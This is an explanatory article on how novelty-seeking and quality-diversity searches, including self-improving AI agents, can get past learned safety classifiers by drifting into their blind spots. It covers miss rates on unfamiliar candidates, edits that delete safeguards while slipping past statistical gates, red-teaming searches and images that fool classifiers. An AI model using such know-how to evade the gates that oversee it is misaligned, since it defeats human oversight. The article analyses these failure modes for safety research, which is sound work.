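# How novelty-seeking search finds the blind spots of built-in safety classifiers

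## Open-ended search and the safety filter inside it

Open-ended search is an automated process designed to keep producing new and varied candidates rather than converge on one best answer. The candidates can be images, prompts, robot designs, computer programs or AI agents. Such a system usually keeps an archive of past candidates and selects some of them as parents for new ones. The idea comes from evolutionary computation and artificial life. Evolutionary computation improves solutions by copying them with random changes and selecting among the copies. Artificial life researchers build simulated worlds, hoping that evolution in them will keep producing new forms.

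An open-ended search can produce unwelcome results, such as a program that deletes files it shouldn't touch or an image that shows something illegal. Designers therefore often put a safety filter in the search loop to pass or block each candidate. The filter is usually a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell safe from unsafe. The worry is that a search that favours novelty will drift towards candidates unlike any in the classifier's training data and keep whatever passes. Whether that happens depends on how the search picks its candidates and where in the loop the filter sits.

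### Searching without an objective

An ordinary search algorithm has an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that optimizing this score can keep a search from reaching the goal. The intermediate steps toward a solution, which they call stepping stones, may score badly, in which case the search discards them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, where pulling doesn't free your fingers and you have to start by pushing them further in.

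The 2008 paper tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze, using an evolutionary algorithm to breed the small neural networks that steered them. One version rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another ignored the goal and rewarded them for finishing where few earlier robots had finished, and a control version selected at random. On the harder of two mazes, where dead ends lie close to the goal, rewarding closeness produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and rewarding novelty in 39. On the easier maze, rewarding closeness and rewarding novelty both worked every time, but novelty needed about a third as many evaluations (18,274 on average against 56,334).

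These mazes favour novelty search. The experimenters designed the hard one to be deceptive, and the only behaviour that counts is where a robot stops, which limits how many new behaviours are possible. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search is no panacea, and it has no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one.

Novelty needs a number too. The novelty score of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours among the candidates already stored:

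ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on, and "dist" is the designer's chosen measure of difference in behaviour. In the maze, it was the straight-line distance between two robots' stopping points. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and looked for neighbours in both the current population and the archive.

Suppose robots travel down a corridor, the archive holds four that stopped at 1, 2, 4 and 12 metres, and k is 3. A new robot that stops at 3 metres is 1, 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores the average of those distances, 1.33. One that stops at 10 metres is 2, 6 and 8 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 5.33. If the archive admits only robots that score above 3, it adds the second robot but not the first. This addition can lower the scores of later robots. Another robot that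 stops at 10 metres is now 0, 2 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 2.67 and is not added.

In the maze experiment, the threshold for entering the archive also changed. It started at 3, fell by 5% after every 2,500 evaluations without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered over the same stretch. Smaller differences therefore became enough for entry when larger ones ran out. Novelty pressure is a convenient name for any rule that favours candidates for being unlike those already in the archive.

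*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by two conditions, novelty and learnability, both relative to an observer. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random number generator produces new things forever and nobody would call it inventive. The observer watches the system's products up to time t, builds a statistical model from them, and uses it to predict the product at a later time T. The error of that prediction is written ℓ(t, T).

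- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. A model frozen at time t always has worse surprises ahead of it.
- **Learnability:** a model built from a longer history, up to some t′ between t and T, predicts T better, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing static fails the novelty condition because the observer's prediction error stops growing once they have learned the distribution of the noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, since the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets both conditions in its narrow field because people learn from its play and it then finds strategies that beat them.

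Real open-ended systems tend to stop producing novelty eventually. For AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, Hughes and colleagues put the limit at about a month of training. They also say open-ended systems are hard to guide partly because they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". A safety filter that stopped learning before the search began is much like the observer's frozen model.

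### MAP-Elites

Pure novelty search doesn't select for quality. Quality-diversity search is designed to find a collection of candidates that are each good and that differ from one another. MAP-Elites is a simple algorithm of this type, and other researchers were already using it when *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described it in full.

The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which the candidates should vary. For robots, performance might be speed, and the features height and weight. Cutting each feature into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for tall light robots, one for tall heavy robots, and so on. The algorithm generates a batch of random candidates, puts each into the cell where it belongs, and keeps the best one per cell. Then it repeats four steps until time or money runs out:

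1. Draw a filled cell at random and take its occupant as the parent.
2. Copy the parent with a random change (a mutation), perhaps mixing in parts of a second parent.
3. Run the child and measure its performance and its features. The features determine its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, the child moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the child replaces it only by performing better.

Suppose the cell for tall, light robots holds one that moves at 0.8 metres per second. A tall, light child that moves at 0.9 replaces it. A short, heavy child that moves at only 0.1 is also kept if the cell for short, heavy robots is empty. The algorithm has no novelty score, but it still favours novelty because an empty cell accepts the first robot that fits it, however poor.

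Candidates that perform poorly when they enter the grid can turn out useful. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen candidates from an experiment with small neural networks, and found that the lines of descent often passed through many distant regions of the grid. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even at finding the single best network. However, their paper is a preliminary draft, and they said they would redo all of its experiments.

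Archive-based search is now used to design AI agents. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a language model wrote new agents as code, building on a growing archive of its earlier designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar with coding agents that edit themselves, and variants such as the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keep appearing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes self-improving agents in general as moving from research prototypes to deployment.

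### Where the filter can sit

Every loop of this kind generates a candidate, evaluates it, decides whether to store it, and at some point gives people the results. A filter can act at any of these points, and its position determines how much information about the filter reaches the search.

A filter placed before evaluation inspects the candidate's code, text or pixels and can block it before anyone runs it. This takes little compute, and it is the natural place for a check if running a candidate is itself dangerous. However, the filter has only the candidate's description, with no record of its behaviour. The search gets no performance figure or features for a blocked candidate and is left with one fewer child. Designers already use this early position to save time. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge model compares candidate agents and steers the search before any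 task evaluation has finished.

The safety filter can be a condition for entering the archive. Candidates are evaluated first, so the filter can take into account what they did. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies checks of this sort in agents that rewrite their own prompts and rules. In the basic version, the parent and child attempt the same batch of tasks, normally 40, and the child survives only if it solves more of them than the parent. A "veto" version also looks at tasks that contain a trap, such as another user's password left in the notes, and rejects a child that does harm where its parent did none.

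The filter strongly influences the search because blocked candidates leave no descendants. Every parent in the archive has passed the filter, and its children are small variations on it. The search can therefore move towards what the filter accepts, even if it never receives an explanation for a rejection. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise puts a "promotion gate" between generating a candidate and admitting it, so a candidate that does well on the task is not automatically admitted.

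The designer can include the classifier's output in the score by subtracting a penalty proportional to the estimated probability that the candidate is unsafe. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a candidate with performance 0.9 and an estimated 0.7 probability of being unsafe scores 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. It beats a candidate with performance 0.5 and probability 0.1, which scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. A weighted sum therefore lets high performance offset a high estimated risk, to a degree set by the penalty weight someone chose.

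Keeping the objectives separate avoids fixing the trade-off between them in advance. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) runs a multi-objective search over scaffolds, the code and prompts that connect language models into an agent. The paper reports that its safety-seeking mode raised scores on safety benchmarks by an average of 79.4%, while capability scores held steady or improved. The gain is in the same benchmark scores that the search was selecting for.

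If the filter is applied only before release, the search runs to its end unfiltered, and the filter then decides which results people get. *SelfSearch* (2026) evaluates its agents this way, keeping every agent it generates and measuring them only after the search has stopped. The search can't adapt to a safety filter in this position, at least until the designers look at the failures and start another run. The drawback is that unsafe candidates stay in the archive, produce offspring, and run on somebody's machines in the meantime. The filter may also have to discard most of the results.

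The difference between a gate and a score underlies these choices. A gate returns only pass or block, while a score is a graded output that the search can optimize. Most classifiers can serve as either, since they produce a probability and a gate only adds a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and four candidates have estimated probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05 of being unsafe. The gate blocks the first two and passes the others, without distinguishing between candidates within each pair. A mutation that takes a candidate from 0.95 to 0.55 therefore gets no credit. With a score, the same mutation counts as progress and the search builds on it, whether or not the candidate has become any safer.

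A gate rejects unacceptable candidates outright, which researchers in evolutionary computation call the "death penalty". A standard criticism is that the search stalls when very few candidates are acceptable, because the rejected ones don't indicate which direction to search. Designers therefore have a practical reason to prefer a score to a gate.

### Two kinds of error

A learned filter makes mistakes in both directions. A miss is an unsafe candidate that the filter passes. A false alarm is a safe candidate that it blocks. Imagine a trial on 1,000 candidates that people have checked by hand:

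| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 (misses) | 95 | 100 |
| Safe | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |

The filter misses 5 of the 100 unsafe candidates, a miss rate of 5%, and rejects 45 of the 900 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 860 candidates that get through, 5 are unsafe, or roughly one in 170.

Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a gate as a trade between the risk of accepting a harmful update and the loss from rejecting a useful one. So and colleagues measured this trade-off for a gate that accepts a change only when a statistical test finds an improvement. At a strict setting, the gate let through 8% of edits that actually raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. At a looser setting, it let through 54% of them, but also 17% of the edits that deleted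 a safeguard while another still covered for it.

These rates are measured on a particular set of test candidates and apply to new candidates only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones. A candidate is out of distribution when it is unlike the classifier's training data, so the measured accuracy no longer applies to it. For example, a filter might learn to recognise destructive programs from scripts with an explicit delete command, and then be given a program that fills the disk until the operating system purges old files. The filter might still classify this program correctly if what it learned carries over. But for 200 unsafe programs of this kind, the table gives no basis for expecting 10 misses rather than none or 200.

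## Why seeking novelty works against the filter

The argument that a novelty-seeking search undermines its own filter has four premises:

1. Some of the search's proposals are unsafe.
2. The filter misses some unsafe candidates, and it misses a larger share of those that are unlike its training data.
3. Novelty pressure moves the proposals towards candidates unlike the earlier ones, and therefore unlike the training data.
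4. The archive keeps candidates that pass, and children tend to resemble their parents.

If all four conditions hold, unsafe candidates build up in the archive faster than the designers would expect from the measured miss rate. The search needs no information about how the filter works and no reward for getting past it.

The weakest step is the "therefore" in premise 3. The search judges a candidate's novelty against the archive, which can differ from the filter's training data. If the archive holds only abstract patterns, an ordinary photograph counts as novel even if the training data is full of them.

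### Counting the misses

The expected number of unsafe candidates that pass the filter is a sum over all N proposals:

E = u₁·m₁ + u₂·m₂ + … + u_N·m_N

Here uᵢ is the chance that proposal i is unsafe, and mᵢ is the filter's miss rate for proposals of that kind. Three effects can make the sum grow. A higher volume of proposals adds terms. Drift raises the miss rates, because novel proposals are harder for the filter to classify. Inheritance raises both uᵢ and mᵢ for the descendants of a missed candidate.

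Suppose a search makes 10,000 proposals, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. If the filter misses 1% of the unsafe proposals, it lets 2 through. Now suppose that half the proposals are novel, including half the unsafe ones, and that the filter misses 20% of the novel unsafe proposals and still misses 1% of the rest. It then lets 21 through.

| | Proposals | Unsafe | Miss rate | Unsafe candidates that pass |
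|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals familiar | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Half novel: familiar part | 5,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Half novel: novel part | 5,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Ten children from each of the 21 | 210 | 168 | 60% | about 101 |

If the archive has 500 places and keeps all 21 unsafe candidates, 4.2% of it is unsafe, compared with 2% of the unfiltered proposals. Without a filter, an archive that favoured unsafe candidates as strongly could have kept all 200 of them and been 40% unsafe, so the increase from 2% to 4.2% doesn't mean the search would do better without one.

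Keeping all 21 is also the worst case. If the filter raises no false alarms, an archive of 500 drawn at random from everything that passed would hold about one unsafe candidate, and one drawn only from the more novel half would hold about two. For the archive to hold all 21, the missed candidates have to be more novel than most of the safe ones, or perform better.

If 80% of the children are unsafe and the filter misses 60% of those, as assumed in the last row of the table, 210 children produce almost five times as many misses as the 10,000 proposals before them.

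### More proposals, more misses

Making more proposals leads to more misses, even if the search doesn't seek novelty. In the first row of the table, each proposal has a 0.02% chance of being unsafe and getting through. If the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 18% after 1,000 proposals and 86% after 10,000. A million proposals would produce an average of 200 misses. Misses also accumulate in an ordinary search with a fixed goal, but that kind of search usually stops eventually.

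*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that in an endless run, the chance of accepting an unsafe change must keep falling for the total risk to stay finite. A classifier can lower this chance by becoming stricter, but if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it uses, it also rejects more and more safe changes. Scrivens proves that if this chance falls as a power of the step number (for example 1/n²), the expected number of accepted improvements is also finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

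That theorem doesn't cover some slower schedules, but a second result applies to any finite run. If the miss rates add up to 1 over a million steps, a classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while a gate that proves safety accepts about 500,000.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how good the classifier is. For normally distributed features, Scrivens's formula gives 87 if the averages for safe and unsafe changes lie one standard deviation apart, and about 226,000 if they lie four apart. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three test systems, where a classifier would do barely better than chance. The core theorems also assume that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same throughout the run, so they cover the effect of volume but not of drift.

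### Drift towards unfamiliar candidates

Drift matters only if the search moves outwards and the filter gets worse as it does. Decent evidence supports the first condition. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) compared novelty search with random search on reservoir computers, networks whose internal connections stay fixed while only the output is trained. With the same number of evaluations, novelty search spread further in every dimension of behaviour, at every network size tried. The experiment had no safety filter, so it didn't test the second condition.

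*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of possible behaviours. This limits the harm drift can do. Suppose a filter has a blind spot that covers 5% of possible behaviours, but random mutation of ordinary candidates lands there only 0.1% of the time. Novelty search would eventually raise that figure fiftyfold, to about 5%, where it would stay because uniform sampling doesn't favour the blind spot.

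Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On held-back prompts from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points, even though nobody had designed the left-out prompts to get past these classifiers.

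Suppose the scores of malicious and harmless prompts follow normal curves of equal width, and the cut-off always blocks 5% of the harmless prompts. A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 then raises the miss rate from about 2% to about 39%. This is a rough conversion, and Fomin didn't measure these miss rates, but it makes the jump from 1% to 20% in the example look plausible.

The fall happened partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features, depending on the model, were shortcuts of this kind. In a comparison of six datasets, leaving one out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 points for another, so you can't tell how often the filter will miss a candidate just from knowing that it is unfamiliar.

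*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found similar variation among ten guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. All ten did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. The drop was severe for the model with the best overall accuracy and slight for another. However, there were few new prompts and most were deliberately deceptive, so the drop may reflect the prompts' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

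Even a detector built for unfamiliar attacks can miss many of them. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes one for systems of several AI agents. It caught an average of 61.8% of attacks in four categories absent from its training, while two comparison methods caught 19.3% and 3.1%. A 20% miss rate for novel candidates is low compared with even the best of these, which missed 38.2%.

### Missed candidates as parents

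In the constructed example, each missed candidate has on average 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8 unsafe children that also pass the filter. The line of descendants grows while this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If only 20% of the children were unsafe and the filter missed 5% of those, the number would be 0.1 and the line would soon die out. The example uses a high miss rate for the children because a small mutation often leaves intact whatever made the filter miss the parent.

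Novelty pressure also disfavours children that behave like their parents. Such a child has a close neighbour in the archive, so its novelty score is low. In MAP-Elites, it competes with its parent for the same cell. The descendants of an unsafe candidate that the filter missed can fill an archive only if they stay unsafe while differing from one another in the features the search measures.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, measured how widely a candidate's offspring spread across possible outcomes. They ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on three simulated tasks, including a maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. For each candidate, they generated thousands of extra mutants and counted how many cells of an outcome grid the mutants reached. This coverage rose and stayed high long after the search had reached the edges of the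 outcome space. They attribute this to the novelty score, which changes with the archive and population and so keeps rewarding lines of descent that move around.

An unsafe parent whose children vary widely can place descendants in many different cells. But the more the children differ from the parent, the less reason there is to think that 80% of them are unsafe too. The 80% figure is reasonable for a trait that survives most mutations, such as a missing safety check in a long program where each child changes a few lines elsewhere.

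Archives can also preserve ordinary measurement errors. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses the term "illusory archives" for those whose stored solutions may belong in other cells when re-run. Its remedy is to run each solution several times and average the results. This works for random errors, but a classifier with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off gives the same candidate the same answer every time, so repeating the safety check doesn't correct a miss.

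### How far this resembles red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, and some red-teaming tools use the same algorithms as open-ended search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for environments in which AI models that control robots fail. It sorts environments into cells by the internal representation they produce in the robot's model, and maximizes the sum of the highest failure rates found in each cell. When progress stalls, it picks an occupied cell and restarts from the environment with the highest failure rate there. Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts to get harmful answers from language models, also rewards prompts that succeed.

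A novelty search isn't rewarded for reaching the blind spot. If the blind spot covers 5% of the behaviours, about 5% of the search's proposals will land there, while a red-teaming search that finds it will keep refining what it found. Red-teaming results are therefore better evidence of what a search can reach when it is rewarded for getting there, and it's wrong to use them to predict what novelty pressure does by itself.

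In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) looked for starting situations in which a trained controller fails. A pass/fail verdict doesn't show how close a search is to a failure, so they considered pure novelty search a promising way to explore. They report that quality-diversity search found more diverse faults than a dedicated testing tool. This search didn't rely on novelty alone, because its measure of quality favoured situations in which the controller collected little reward, which pushed the search towards failure.

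A novelty search comes closer to red-teaming if unsafe candidates perform better. For example, in a search for programs that free up disk space, a program that deletes files without checking who needs them frees more space than a careful one, so it wins its cell if it passes the filter. The performance measure then favours unsafe candidates, although nobody intended it to. Researchers have studied which of a filter's flaws a search exploits first in experiments with language-model judges.

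The filter can also make unsafe candidates count as more novel, because blocked candidates don't enter the archive and the regions where the filter works well stay empty. In the corridor example, suppose the archive holds four robots that stopped at 1, 2, 4 and 12 metres. Stopping beyond 20 metres is unsafe, and the filter has blocked every robot that did so. It then misses one that stops at 25 metres. That robot's three nearest neighbours are 13, 21 and 23 metres away, so it scores 19, far above the entry threshold of 3. In MAP-Elites it would move into an empty cell. This effect depends on the measured features separating unsafe candidates from safe ones, and it goes away if the search also keeps a record of blocked candidates.

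### When the argument fails

Premise 2 doesn't hold when the filter uses an exact test, meaning it checks a property by proof or exhaustive calculation. Its miss rate for that property is then zero, no matter how many candidates the search produces or how far they drift. The search can still produce candidates that are unsafe in ways the test doesn't cover.

A filter that blocks the unfamiliar removes premise 2 in a different way. It measures how typical candidates are of known safe ones, rather than comparing them with known harms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector of this kind and says it can in principle flag attack strategies that nobody has labelled. The main risk it identifies is false alarms on harmless inputs that differ from the safe training data. An operator may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more unsafe inputs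 through. False alarms are a serious problem for an open-ended search, because it is supposed to produce harmless candidates that differ from earlier ones. If such a filter blocked 95% of both safe and unsafe novel candidates in the constructed example, it would pass only 5 of the 100 unsafe ones, but also only 245 of the 4,900 safe ones.

The argument also fails if the diversity features are unrelated to the filter's errors. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that what novelty search explores depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot described only by the direction it faces at the end. It can reach every possible value by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. Similarly, if an image filter makes errors on dark scenes and the search only rewards variety in the number of objects, there is no particular reason for the images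 to get darker. This doesn't reliably protect the filter, since features that look unrelated may be correlated in practice, and designers rarely have a list of their filter's errors when they choose the features.

Finally, the search may be unable to reach anything unsafe. A robot arm that is too short to touch a person can't hit one, however novel its movements are, and a program without network access can't send anyone's data elsewhere. uᵢ is then zero for that kind of harm, so the miss rate doesn't matter. This guarantee depends on the physical or software limits holding.

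### Control, creativity and the case against the worry

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a tension between control and creativity. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and hopes they lead somewhere good, instead of specifying the result. Evolution, for instance, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. They think this indirectness may make safety harder to achieve than in ordinary search.

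They don't claim the problem is hopeless, and they say they offer few confident recommendations. Their examples from biology are mixed. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. In both successes, people selected directly for the trait they wanted, generation after generation. A filter that only removes the worst candidates applies much weaker pressure.

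Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a benchmark called selective discovery. Its simplest form requires a novelty search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. This is stricter than keeping unsafe candidates out of the archive, because a filter that acts after evaluation cannot prevent the crash.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) come closer to the argument about filters in their position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, writing that seeking diversity "can inadvertently drive exploration into unsafe or misaligned regions". They also treat safety as changing over time. In their account, an observer estimates a product's expected harm from what they have seen so far and accepts the product if the estimate is below some threshold. Later products can exceed the threshold even if earlier ones did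 not, so a certificate issued at one point doesn't cover the rest of the run.

Their broader claim is that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They argue for this and illustrate it with OpenClaw, but they don't measure it. OpenClaw is an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. OpenClaw looks like a fast-growing software project with poor security, and they don't compare it with a slower or less novel one.

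The formula supports a weaker version of the claim. With a fixed learned filter, a faster search makes more proposals and novelty tends to raise the miss rate, so both tend to let more unsafe proposals through. "Necessarily" is too strong because a better filter can improve safety without making the search slower or less varied. One of the paper's suggestions is to keep exploration close to known safe behaviour, and it adds that language-model judges could estimate novelty and risk in complex domains. The same argument would apply to such a judge, because it would also be a learned filter.

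There is a good case that the worry is overstated, because most novel candidates may be useless. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". A program that crashes on its first line is novel in a sense, but it does no damage. In the constructed example, 2% of the proposals in each half were unsafe. If only 0.1% of the novel ones were unsafe, 5 unsafe novel candidates would reach the filter and 1 would pass. The total number of unsafe candidates that pass would be back to 2, despite the miss rate of 20%. The filter may also lower the share of novel candidates that are unsafe, because it removes most unsafe parents, and safe parents may have fewer unsafe children.

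The misses can also help repair the filter. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a quality-diversity search guided by a neural network that predicts the results of a simulation. The network starts untrained, so the search first fills its archive using wrong predictions. The system then runs a sample of the stored candidates in the real simulator, adds the correct results to the training data, retrains the network and empties the archive before searching again. Over time, retraining corrects the network's errors, and the archive's variety helps by providing varied training examples.

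Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make systems more robust, but argue that the same methods can still produce failures under conditions no one has tested. Whether retraining keeps up depends largely on where the correct labels come from. In scenario generation, the simulator provides them automatically. If a person has to read each program to judge whether it is safe, at five minutes each, checking 10,000 proposals takes 833 hours, and checking only the 500 in the archive takes about 42.

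## Evolved images that image classifiers accept

The case against learned filters depends on the claim that they make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was an early demonstration of how large those mistakes can be. It used an image classifier to score images in a MAP-Elites search. The search produced images that the classifier labelled as digits, starfish or baseballs with near certainty, although people saw only static or abstract patterns.

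The classifiers weren't safety filters, and labelling a patch of static "starfish" is harmless. But the error has the same form as a safety filter's miss, because a candidate that should fail the test scores highly.

The experiment used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies handwritten digits and was trained on 60,000 examples from the MNIST collection. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each network assigns a confidence to every class, and its confidences add up to 100%. On ordinary test images, the class with the highest confidence was wrong 0.94% of the time for LeNet and 42.6% of the time for AlexNet.

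### One cell per class

The grid had one cell for each class, and a picture's score in a cell was the classifier's confidence that the picture belonged to that class. Each new picture replaced the existing one in every cell where it scored higher, so one picture could fill several cells. The search needed only these scores, not access to the network's weights.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the pictures in two ways. The direct encoding stores one number for each pixel of a digit and three for each pixel of an ImageNet picture, for a total of 196,608 numbers per ImageNet picture. The pictures start as random noise. At first, a mutation changes about a tenth of the numbers, each independently of the others, and the pictures look like television static.

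The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its nodes apply simple functions that create regular patterns. For example, a bell curve centred on the middle of the picture makes its left and right sides symmetrical, and a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. Because the same network colours every pixel, one mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way.

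CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people bred CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents, and AlexNet's top label for a picture often fitted the name its breeder had given it. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce recognisable pictures too.

### What the classifiers accepted

On digits, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, and CPPNs took only a few. The CPPN images give some idea of what LeNet had learned, since those classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

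Static worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real test photographs and 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly. Raising the confidence cut-off wouldn't have helped, because a cut-off high enough to reject half of the CPPN images would also have rejected more than half of the correctly labelled photographs.

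Many CPPN images contained something typical of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that set a class apart, so the images didn't need to show the rest of the object. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

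Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fool. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, so AlexNet had more training pictures of these animals and may have overfitted less. It's also possible that an image resembling one breed of spaniel resembles other breeds too. Confidences must add up to 100%, so similar classes would then split the total.

### Retraining and the ensemble

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again with CPPNs.

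On digits, they continued for 15 rounds, counting the original network as the first. By the last round, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell to 72.52% in the fourth round and 76.13% in the seventh, but both times it rose back above 97% in the next round.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class held 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Without this surplus, retraining didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

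The retrained network had learned to recognise CPPN images in general. When given 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 (64%) in the extra class. The paper counts these as correct, since CPPNs did produce the pictures. But if the network were used as a filter in a search for recognisable CPPN pictures, these would be false alarms, and the filter would discard almost two thirds of the pictures the search was meant to find. The usual accuracy test would not reveal this, because the error rate on ImageNet's original test photographs was 42.6% both before and after retraining.

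Even the fooling images could be worth keeping, depending on the purpose of the search. Nguyen and colleagues entered some in a juried student art exhibition that accepted 35.5% of submissions, and the images won an award.

They also tried an ensemble, scoring each image by the average confidence of three networks (CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet). Within 4,000 generations, the search found images that averaged at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, each network must have given these images at least 70%, so they fooled all three. The median across classes was 65.2%, which suggests the ensemble was harder to fool, although CaffeNet and AlexNet have very similar designs.

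The search used all three networks for scoring, so it could adapt to all of them. Images kept their label much less often on a network that had not been used to evolve them. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to only 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same top label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet.

### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

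Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that these networks are discriminative models, which estimate p(y | X), the probability of label y given image X. Such a model learns the boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that contains training images. An image deep inside that region can get a confident label without resembling any training image.

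A classifier with a single feature x shows how this happens. Suppose the training images of class A cluster around x = 1 and those of class B around x = −1, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the probability of A is:

p(A | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

This gives 88% at x = 1, in the middle of class A, and 99.9999998% at x = 10, where there are no training images. The classifier becomes more confident as x moves away from the boundary, even though the input looks less like a typical A.

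A generative model would estimate the joint probability p(y, X), and with it p(X), how likely the image is to occur. In the example, x = 10 is more than 10¹⁷ times less likely than x = 1, so a system could treat the label as unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet. They also suspected that the networks had learned the parts and textures of objects more than their overall shape, which would explain why repeating a feature raised the confidence.

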